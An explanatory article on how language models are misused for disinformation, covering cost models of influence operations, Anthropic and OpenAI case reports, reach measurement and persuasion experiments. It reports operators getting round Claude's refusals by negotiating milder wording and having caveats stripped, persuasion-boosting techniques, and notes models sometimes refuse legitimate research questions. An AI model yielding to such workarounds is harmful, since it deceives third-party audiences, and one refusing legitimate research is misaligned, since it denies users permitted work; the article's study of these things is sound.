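# Misuse of language models for disinformation and harmful instructions, and why unreliable output is still dangerous

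## What the terms mean and how a language model produces text

A language model is a computer program that produces text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to draft letters, translate, write software and answer questions. People can also use them to deceive others or to get step-by-step help in hurting them. Some of what the models write is wrong, but wrong output can still be dangerous, because a propagandist may want false text and someone who trusts a wrong answer can come to harm without anybody intending it.

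### How a model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "The study found that". A model might then give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens.

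Always picking the most likely token produces dull, repetitive text. If the program instead draws at random from the unadjusted probabilities, an odd word soon turns up, because each one is improbable but there are so many of them. Most systems therefore adjust the probabilities before drawing, using a setting called temperature. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In Barolo's example, "participants" starts out about 2.7 times as likely as "students". At a temperature of 0.5 it becomes about 7 times as likely, and at a temperature of 2 only 1.6 times. Because the program draws at random at every step, the same request can produce a different answer each time.

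The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next token at each position in trillions of tokens of existing text, mostly from the web. A training algorithm compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. The procedure does not check whether the text is true. It produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, a base model may continue with more questions, since questions often appear in lists.

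Developers then train the base model further on instructions paired with good responses. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned from roughly 13,000 examples that people had written. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative responses to the same request, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. These later stages of training also produce refusals by making "I can't help with that" the probable continuation after certain kinds of request. Because refusal is a learned tendency and not a fixed rule, models sometimes turn down legitimate research questions that resemble harmful ones, as Barolo notes, and sometimes answer requests that their developers trained them to refuse.

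For that reason, companies usually combine the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests or replies. Safeguards are measures a provider takes to limit harmful use, including trained refusals, filters and account bans.

### Fluency, accuracy and reliability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, prints two replies to a riddle, both adapted from real ones. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until somebody grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. One model answered that it was a sugar cube. It explained that a sugar cube is white but looks dark in coffee, that people keep sugar on a high shelf and then crush it, and that the cube stays dry until it drops into the drink. It ended by praising the wordplay. Another system wrote out intermediate steps, tried a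 pencil and a candle, and reached the right answer, a coffee bean.

The sugar-cube reply is as grammatical, orderly and confident in tone as the correct one. A reader who doesn't know the riddle has to stop at the admission that sugar is white to notice that something is wrong. This is unsurprising, because the model draws each token according to how well it fits the words before it and does not look the answer up in a store of facts. A well-organized explanation reads much the same whether or not its conclusion is true.

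Fluency is how natural and well-formed a text reads, whether or not it is true. Accuracy is the share of a model's answers or claims that are correct. Reliability is how consistently a model gives a correct or usable output over repeated and varied requests. Two models can be equally accurate but differ in reliability. If both score 70% on a set of ten questions, a steady model might get the same seven right every time, while an erratic one has a 70% chance of getting any given question right. Someone who asks the erratic model a question twice will get one right and one wrong answer 42% of the time, and so has a fair chance of noticing a problem. The steady model repeats the same error on the three questions it gets wrong, which the user may take for confirmation. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, whether or not it repeats the error.

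### Deception, guidance and the people involved

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of those who spread it, and disinformation is the part of it that somebody spreads in order to deceive. For example, a person who invents a notice that a polling station has moved, to keep opponents from voting, is spreading disinformation. A neighbour who believes the notice and passes it on word for word is spreading misinformation. A provider who wants to stop a model from writing such false notices also has difficulty judging intent, because an honest election clerk and a saboteur can type the same request.

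An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. Everything it says about its subject can be true. For example, a network of invented citizens who praise a policy for its real merits would qualify.

The other kind of misuse is getting help with harmful tasks. Operational guidance means instructions specific and ordered enough for someone to act on. A bread recipe with quantities, times and temperatures is operational guidance, while the fact that yeast makes bread rise is general knowledge. Whether such guidance matters depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the internet alone. A correct answer adds no uplift if any search engine would also have turned it up.

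*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) keeps the term but asks developers to publish separate scores for people alone, the model alone and people working with the model, along with uplift ratios and margins of error. The separate scores are useful because testing a model alone can badly overstate what people gain from it. Suppose 20% of novices finish a task unaided, 30% finish it with a model, and the model alone succeeds 60% of the time. The uplift ratio is 1.5, but much of the model's ability did not reach the novices.

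It also matters who makes the request and who reads the output. Someone who means harm chooses the request, can judge whether the reply serves their purpose, and can discard it and ask again. Someone who asks in good faith, say about a dose of medicine, wants the truth and suffers if the answer is wrong. Someone who comes across generated text on a social network made no request and may not know that a model wrote it. Trained refusals act on requests, so they can hinder the person who means harm but do little for someone who asks an innocent question and gets a wrong answer. They protect the social network reader only by preventing some texts from being generated.

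### Hosted and open-weight models

How much a provider can do about misuse depends on where the model runs. With a hosted model, the provider keeps the parameters, also called weights, on computers it controls. Users reach the model through a website, an app or an API, which lets other software send requests. Every request passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can log or filter requests, close the accounts that sent them, and correct a fault for everyone at once. But it may not know how the output is used. For example, it may see a request for fifty hotel reviews without seeing where the reviews end up.

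An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. People often call such models "open source", though most developers don't release the training data or code. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on material they choose. This makes safeguards much easier to remove than on a hosted model. The developer also cannot take the release back. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, hosting sites such as Hugging Face can deter many casual abusers by deleting a model, but copies on other sites and private disks remain.

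Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept most of this, even though one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open models itself. They write that after release, developers cannot monitor use, detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. They add that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This limits the risk only partly because, as they also point out, a single modified copy can circulate widely, and later users then need the hardware but not the skill to fine-tune the model themselves.

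Open release also has benefits. Outside researchers can inspect the model, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and groups that could never afford to train a model can adapt one. Developers can also try to make the weights less dangerous before publishing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which removing harmful material from the training data prevented malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken some useful abilities. This approach works better for dangerous technical knowledge than for disinformation, because writing a misleading news story takes no special knowledge beyond the ability to write a news story.

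### GPT-2 and the first arguments about misuse

These questions first drew wide attention in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI withheld the full model and published a much smaller one. GPT-2 was weak by present standards. Even on well-covered topics such as Brexit, only about half of its samples were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

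A day later, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academic language researchers had reacted largely negatively, some saying that the model was nothing special and that the company had no reason to withhold it except publicity. Six months later, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described a community still split over whether withholding the model had been a smart precaution or a stunt.

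OpenAI meanwhile released versions of the model in stages, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. The gaps between releases gave staff time to look for abuse. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that malicious use of the 774-million version might still change the plan.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2. They sorted potential abusers into low-skilled people with few resources, moderately skilled programmers who might build something like a spam tool, and well-funded expert groups, such as state-sponsored ones. They then monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse,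 and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and the researchers attributed their interest to press coverage. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

That result is useful evidence about amateurs who plan in public, but it is very little evidence about the expert groups, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge. They knew that several governments had already experimented with language models. The model's output also needed a good deal of sorting, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators grew more reliable and coherent. The company could not have held the technology back for long, since students at Brown University built and published a similar model within the nine months.

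Readers can find fluent text credible even when they notice errors in it. In a study that informed OpenAI's release of the largest version of GPT-2, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's news stories. The average score rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 and then 6.91 for the two larger ones. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the largest version. But in their written comments, many participants explained inaccuracies away, and even those who noted them said they based their scores on how plausible the story was.

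By October 2020 OpenAI had GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and offered it only through an API. That month researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss the model under a rule that keeps speakers anonymous. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) records their disagreement about disinformation. One participant doubted that the risk was large, arguing that photography and Photoshop had raised similar fears and made the public warier, and that hiring writers might still be more cost-effective. Others thought a model would be much cheaper than training and paying people. The participants agreed that these costs should be measured.

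Much of the dispute is about which costs to count. A model's text costs almost nothing to generate, but if only half the samples are usable, someone has to read two to get one, so some of the labour shifts from writing to sorting. The sorting shrinks as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that distributing content often costs more than producing it. If writing takes up a fifth of an operation's budget, a model that writes for free saves at most a fifth, unless its text also spreads further or persuades better than the hired writers' text would have.

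## How disinformation is made with a language model

In 2020, the developers of GPT-3 at OpenAI considered how useful it would be to propagandists. They imagined a social media bot that produces reliable posts 99% of the time and incoherent ones the other 1%. They argued that such a bot could save labour, but a person would still have to filter its output, which would limit how far the operation could grow.

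Suppose the bot writes 10,000 posts a day, and about 100 of them are bad. The operator doesn't know which ones, so finding them means reading all 10,000. At 15 seconds a post, that takes about 42 hours, more than five people can manage in an eight-hour day. A better model that wrote only one bad post in a thousand wouldn't shorten the job, because the operator's readers would still have to check every post to find the ten bad ones.

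The operator may decide not to check the posts. At $6 an hour, 42 hours of reading cost about $250, or $2.50 for each of the 100 bad posts. That is worth paying only if a bad post does the operator more than $2.50 of harm, for example by giving away a fake account that took weeks to build up. Checking becomes harder to justify as the model gets more reliable, because with one bad post in a thousand, the price of catching each one rises to $25. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) notes that full automation may work perfectly well if a campaign aims only to distract people and the quality of each post doesn't matter. A propagandist who sends out 100 garbled posts may lose a few fake accounts, whereas a bank that sent its customers 100 garbled answers a day would soon get complaints.

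### What a usable post costs

Many campaigns do need presentable posts, and then somebody reviews the output and throws away what doesn't fit. Let g be the cost of generating a post, r the cost of reviewing it, and p the share of posts that turn out to be usable. An operator who generates N posts spends N × (g + r) and keeps N × p of them. Dividing one by the other gives

cost per usable post = (g + r) / p

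Suppose a person can write a post for $2, while a model can generate one for a cent, plus 40 cents' worth of someone's time to review it. If half the model's output is usable, each usable post costs 82 cents. If only a tenth is usable, each costs $4.10, and the operator would do better to hire writers. The model is cheaper once more than about 20% of its output is usable (0.41 / 2). Even GPT-2 might have reached that rate on familiar topics.

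Because generation is cheap, the break-even point depends almost entirely on how much faster people review posts than write them. Here they review five times as fast, so the break-even point is about one in five. At twice as fast, it would be about one in two. Even a perfect model can't save more than about 80% in this example if someone still reads every post, whereas an operator who skips the review pays a cent a post.

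Musser replaced invented prices like these with estimates. Musser used job advertisements and press reports about the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts, and about an apparently related group. They suggested that workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, which averages out at 44 cents a post. Nobody had measured how fast propagandists review machine-written text, so Musser assumed, based on studies of programmers using AI coding assistants, that reviewing is 2 to 10 times as fast as writing.

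Musser then drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges. On average, the model became cheaper than human writers once 25% of its output was usable, and 95% of the results fell between 12% and 51%. Most of that spread comes from the assumed review speed, the input with the weakest evidence. Models of the time were probably past the threshold anyway. In an earlier experiment that Musser cites, researchers had GPT-3 write 18 propaganda articles, and only two failed to make the intended point.

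If 75% of a model's output is usable, it would save an estimated $3 million on ten million posts, about two-thirds of the cost of writing them. Ten million posts is realistic for a government. Twitter's data on accounts it removed suggest that networks linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each posted more than that by the end of 2021. But $3 million is not much money for a government, and Musser points out that maintaining many fake accounts often costs more than writing their posts. The estimate also leaves out quality. Repeated text and mistranslated idioms have often helped investigators recognise propaganda, and a model makes fewer such mistakes than a tired employee writing in a second language.

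### Whether monitoring raises the cost

Musser also estimated how much it costs an operator when the company that hosts a model closes accounts for misuse, assuming that each closure takes between half an hour and two hours of work to get around. If the hosted model is the only one available and 75% of its output is usable, human writers become cheaper when the company has about a 4% chance of detecting the operator at each output, which means an account lasts for 25 outputs on average.

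An open-weight model limits how much monitoring can add to the operator's costs, because the operator can switch to it and nobody can close the account. The added cost can't exceed what the operator would lose by using the lower-quality model. Musser estimates that if the open model performs 90% as well, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 over ten million posts. Musser gives a figure of $740,000 for a hosted model that is usable 75% of the time and an open one that is usable 70% of the time. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since the second pair of models is closer in quality and the cost should be lower, but both are well below the $3 million that the operator saves.

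Operators don't always take the cheapest route. Musser suspected that they would stick with whatever was easiest to use, and many have kept returning to ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an operation Anthropic had exposed that year was linked to the same actor as one OpenAI had disrupted the year before. That actor had moved from one monitored model to another. Monitoring therefore still catches operators who, according to the cost model, should have left monitored models, and the investigations have produced most of the public evidence about how these operations work.

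### Planning and writing

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude, the company's model. Anthropic chose them as the most notable it had found, so they are not typical. Its investigators could see the operators' requests and Claude's responses, but they had to rely on public posts, press reports and information from other companies to learn what happened to the text afterwards.

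Much of this was office work. The users of three Iranian accounts, each of which Anthropic tied to a state propaganda institution, had Claude draft operating manuals, systems of invented personas, lists of targets and a plan for the Supreme Leader's funeral. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator who worked through a local radio station had Claude write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also used Claude to score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator kept the weighting but gave it neutral labels. Anthropic thinks the Iranian planning alone would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office. The filtering problem hardly arises with such documents, because the person who asks for a contract or a plan would read it anyway.

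The operation that came closest to fully automating its writing was in Bangladesh. One person in Gaibandha District wrote a program that requested fake news in Bengali from Claude, always in batches of 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. Other software turned the text into audio and video and queued the videos on YouTube. The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in the uprising of July 2024, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents, among other things. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for them.

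The operator wanted stories simple enough that "even village people understand" and aimed them at rural supporters with limited literacy. Most of the output was probably usable, although almost none of it was true. Hallucinations did no damage because the stories were supposed to be false, and viewers would probably overlook a clumsy sentence in a video. A story that praised the wrong party would have failed, but current models seldom make that mistake when the request names the party.

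A Kenyan operator kept more control, using Claude only to produce posts in volume and make them seem to come from many different people. The operator chose the topics, talking points and hashtags, then had Claude turn them into batches of exactly 50 posts meant to look like spontaneous remarks by ordinary citizens. Many praised a cabinet minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator also advertised retail brands this way.

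### Rewriting and translation

The largest output in Anthropic's collection came from LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. It ran about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms and published at least 8,913 articles on them in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch. For others, the agency's software gave Claude articles by real journalists and prompted it to rewrite them with a political slant suited to a particular country. Claude sometimes slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences, or added politics to a story that had none. The sites followed no single ideology, so Anthropic concluded that the agency sold its services to whoever paid. Anthropic could not identify the customers.

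Language models are suited to rewriting because the source already contains the names, dates and places. The model has less to invent, so it is less likely to write something absurd. The result is also hard to debunk because much of it is true. Every request from LKM specified the same layout, exact character limits and three or four links to other pages on the site, which let the software publish the replies automatically.

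The routine left traces, though. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. All the sites shared infrastructure, and Anthropic could connect them to a single account.

Translation lets people write for countries whose languages they don't speak well. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably in China, whose users asked in Chinese for posts in English and Chinese. The posts criticised American data centers and were written as if by Americans from various backgrounds. The three Iranian institutions worked in six languages and planned for 20.

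Russian state media used Claude as an extra member of the newsroom. Anthropic removed four accounts there:

- A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian articles for Sputnik's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti.
- A contractor took material from Telegram and produced articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's Spanish service, under the eye of a Sputnik producer.
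- An employee of a state-owned outlet prepared captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live television, and at least some of this went on air.
- Text from Claude also appeared word for word in a post by Sputnik Africa.

These outlets already had editors, who could review the model's drafts as part of their normal work. With the model, each employee could produce more. Anthropic could not tell what share of the outlets' material had passed through Claude.

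In one case tied to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims in its draft as unverified, and the operator told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed. The caveats were appropriate, but the audience got the version without them. Caveats help someone who asks in good faith and wants to know how far to trust the answer, but they don't protect third parties if the person making the request can have them deleted.

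Claude's refusals prevented serious harm in one case and mostly delayed the operator in another. In the first, Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, and the operator used anonymous sources instead. Being named could have made those people targets of the security forces. In the second, a Turkish company was building a platform to manipulate elections in Malaysia. Claude refused several requests, but the operator then negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same product.

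### Invented authors and outlets

Readers and editors judge a text partly by who seems to have written it, so operations also invent sources. LKM signed its articles with the names of journalists who did not exist. It gave each site a matching account on X and used more than 250 other accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, to comment on the articles. The Malaysian platform managed about a thousand fake accounts.

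Anthropic also found that people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had used Claude to imitate a real activist. They had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to learn the activist's style, then used it to hold live conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts had no idea that a machine was involved. A hired writer could also imitate the style, but would need a long time to read that many posts and could not talk to dozens of people at once.

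In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two campaigns that got real organisations to carry their material. The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write the messages pitching them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets.

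NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) names two of the outlets. The Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. At Daily Kos, an American site, one of the fake authors posted in a community section that anyone can join and that staff don't review beforehand, so not every published article had been accepted by an editor. Editors who did accept articles had in effect checked the quality of the operation's output for it. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to produce English that legitimate outlets would publish.

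The Russian campaign set up a think tank called the Social Research Center, headed by an invented woman named Mia Clark. The center recruited researchers in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. According to OpenAI, the researchers produced most of its published material themselves, in good faith. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to write forged "leaked" documents and scripts for fake audio recordings, but these fakes were a minority of the work. The reports to superiors gave investigators much of their evidence, including discussions of pay, hiring and firing.

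Another Russian campaign used the reputations of real experts without asking them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. The institute's website listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, and much of the research on the site appeared to be copied from elsewhere. A model can write a plausible research paper, but the operators needed real people to give an unknown institute a history and a reputation.

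### Distribution and the Breakout Scale

The model contributes least to the final stage, which is getting the text in front of people. Software can publish posts on a schedule, as in Bangladesh, and Claude helped the operators in Malaysia build dashboards for controlling their fake accounts, but none of this supplies an audience. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, made this point in 2024, when the company announced its first action against influence operations. He said in an NPR story carried by LAist that AI increases volume and improves translation but doesn't solve the main problem of getting the content in front of people in a way that seems credible.

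Nimmo had earlier devised the measure that both OpenAI and Anthropic use for reach. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, a paper from 2020, starts from the difficulty that investigators rarely know what an operation wanted to achieve and can't easily observe whether it changed anyone's behaviour. They can observe where its material went. The scale therefore asks whether the material stayed on one platform and whether it stayed in one community, meaning a group of users who mostly follow one another. It has six categories:

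1. The material stays in one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms but in one community, or reaches several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. It crosses into the established media.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it or respond to it.
6. It leads to a change of policy or another concrete action, or it contains a call for violence.

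The table below lists the operations that the two companies rated in their September and October 2026 reports. Anthropic gave no single rating to the Russian state-media accounts.

| Operation | Output or means | Category | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 posts | 1 | Anthropic |
| LKM Company, France | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | 2 | Anthropic |
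| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | 2 | Anthropic |
| Exiled Iranian opposition | Impersonation, AI-generated avatars, the group's own media | 2 | Anthropic |
| Bangladeshi fake news | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | 3 | Anthropic |
| Iranian state institutions | Manuals, personas and posts in six languages | 3 | Anthropic |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake accounts, reports and UN testimony | 3 | Anthropic |
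| Central African radio | Daily broadcasts on FM radio | 4 | Anthropic |
| Iranian fake journalists | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 | OpenAI |
| Russian think tank in Latin America | Research by real staff, forged documents and audio | 5 | OpenAI |

Volume and reach are little related in this list. LKM published about 90 times as many articles as the Iranian fake journalists but ranked two categories lower in reach.

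### How many people the material reached

Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no engagement from real people. Investigators could see hardly any engagement with LKM's nearly 9,000 articles, and the Kenyan posts never spread beyond a circle of fake accounts and local influencers. OpenAI's experience is similar. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reports that few of the campaigns the company tracks rise above Category Two, and that the two "false front" cases were the first OpenAI considered high-impact.

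Both companies stand to benefit from this finding, since low reach suggests that they acted in time. But *Cheap Tricks*, by the social network analysis firm Graphika, comes to much the same conclusion from likes, shares and other public data. Graphika found that AI has made operations easier and cheaper to create, and that those relying on mass-produced, low-quality content get minimal engagement.

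The true reach may be somewhat greater. Anthropic closed several operations before they had time to build an audience, so their low numbers don't show what they would have achieved if left alone. Operators who run open-weight models on their own machines don't appear in these reports. Public counts also miss some audiences, such as radio listeners. In Bangladesh, Anthropic saw matching videos on several channels but could not trace all of the output.

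Other figures are exaggerated. The Malaysian platform's dashboards recorded millions of views for one official's account, but the operators' own software produced those figures, and the service included generating artificial views. The Russians in Latin America took credit in their internal reports for events they had not caused. Operators who have to justify their salaries have good reason to overstate results, and language models now make it easy to write a fluent report.

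The operations that reached a real audience used channels that already had one. The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic put material on Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, had created and funded in 2017. Russian television broadcast text from the state-media accounts. Even on established channels, the audience could be small. The one Telegram post that Anthropic could match exactly had about 2,000 views.

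The Iranian fake journalists used the same model to write batches of social media comments and full articles, which allows something close to a controlled comparison. The comments attracted few likes, views or replies. The articles could reach far more people, because the group placed them in outlets that already had readers. Antoniuk reports that one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. It isn't known how many people read the articles, and Johnson notes that they often drew few comments or reactions too.

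The Russian campaign reached Category Five because people outside it acted on its fabrications or spread the results. Its operators reported that they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. According to NPR, a Peruvian outlet confirmed that one school had held such an event. A Polish news site reported the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the same group released a fake recording in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off the supply to La Paz, which the government denied.

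A model may have helped with the letters and the script, but a person can write a script for a short recording in a few minutes. The campaigns worked because the operators knew which old quarrel would interest Polish readers and when people in La Paz would be frightened. OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

The cost formula can account for this by counting readers instead of posts. Suppose a generated post costs 2 cents and three people see it, while a carefully prepared article costs $50 and 25,000 people see it in an established outlet. The post costs about 0.7 cents per reader and the article 0.2 cents. Making the post cheaper would reduce its cost per reader, but finding ten more readers would reduce it more. A model that polishes the article and the message to the editor may therefore be worth more to an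 operator than one that produces another 10,000 posts.

Low engagement also matters less to some operations than to others. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits campaigns that need to go viral but has limits for others. In the campaign that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses. That text only needed to reach a few dozen diplomats. LKM designed its articles partly to raise its sites' search engine rankings, and pages that hardly anyone visits can still supply a chatbot with a false answer.

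The ratings also don't measure how many people saw something or what they thought of it. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three because they appeared on several channels and platforms, though it found no evidence of an audience beyond those accounts. A government denial shows that officials took a rumour seriously, but not that the public believed it. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

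## Whether machine-written falsehoods change beliefs

To test whether machine-written text changes people's opinions, researchers randomly assign some people to read a language model's text or talk with a model, then compare their opinions with those of people who did neither. These experiments leave little doubt that a model can change people's opinions and make them believe falsehoods. But researchers usually pay participants for their attention, and the main dispute is over how much of the effect remains when people aren't paid.

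### Recognising false tweets

In an early experiment, *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) had GPT-3 write accurate and false tweets about subjects such as vaccines, climate change and 5G. They mixed these with real tweets and asked 697 people which were true and which came from a machine. People recognised 92% of the false tweets by humans as false, and 89% of those by GPT-3. They recognised 84% of GPT-3's accurate tweets as accurate, compared with 72% of those by humans. GPT-3 therefore both informed and misinformed people better than human writers did, but its advantage was 12 percentage points for accurate tweets and only 3 for false ones.

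On average, the respondents did no better than chance at telling which tweets a machine had written. But the study doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed. A quiz about true and false tweets makes people wary, and someone who mistakes a false tweet about 5G for a true one may soon forget it.

### Changing political opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured changes of opinion directly. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then chatted with a model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the statements again. Participants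 could stop chatting after two turns and still get paid, but the average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If the people who talked with the model average 60 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 10 points. Everyone could have moved a little or a few people could have moved a lot, so a 10-point effect doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

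A typical conversation moved people about 9 points. Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by a model. Talking with GPT-4o moved people about 10 points, 2.9 points (41%) more than the roughly 7 points from reading its message. With GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.6 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. Influence operations mostly produce posts and articles, so they can expect something like the smaller effect of the written message at best, and only on people who read the text.

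Many warnings about AI persuasion concern arguments tailored to the individual. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's opinion and reasons, and sometimes also details such as age, gender and party. Tailoring added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Model size mattered more, adding about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. But two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers assumed were the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after pre-training.

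The researchers also optimised models for persuasion. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for open-weight models but only 0.6 for commercial models such as GPT-4.5. It raised Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator who switches to a small open-weight model to avoid monitoring may therefore lose less persuasive power than the difference in size suggests.

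Anyone who could write a prompt could get a similar gain. Models told to provide facts and evidence achieved 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told simply to be as persuasive as possible. The simple instruction also outperformed two techniques from political psychology, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing.

Hackenburg and colleagues think that models persuade largely by making many checkable claims. They counted 466,769 such claims in about 91,000 conversations, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Across the different instructions, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the margin of error ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so this figure alone is weak evidence. The optimised open-weight models also made more claims without being instructed to, which is more convincing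 evidence.

### The trade-off with accuracy

A model that makes more claims will make more false ones even if its error rate stays the same. In these experiments the error rate usually rose too. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. They counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% of claims did. The table shows how changing the model or its instructions affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims.

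| Change | Persuasion, in points | Accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the reply with the highest predicted effect (open-weight models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Asking for facts and evidence | +2.3 (average for all models) | −16 (March 2025 GPT-4o) |
| Fine-tuning on the most persuasive conversations (open-weight models) | +0.3 (may be chance) | +4.9 |
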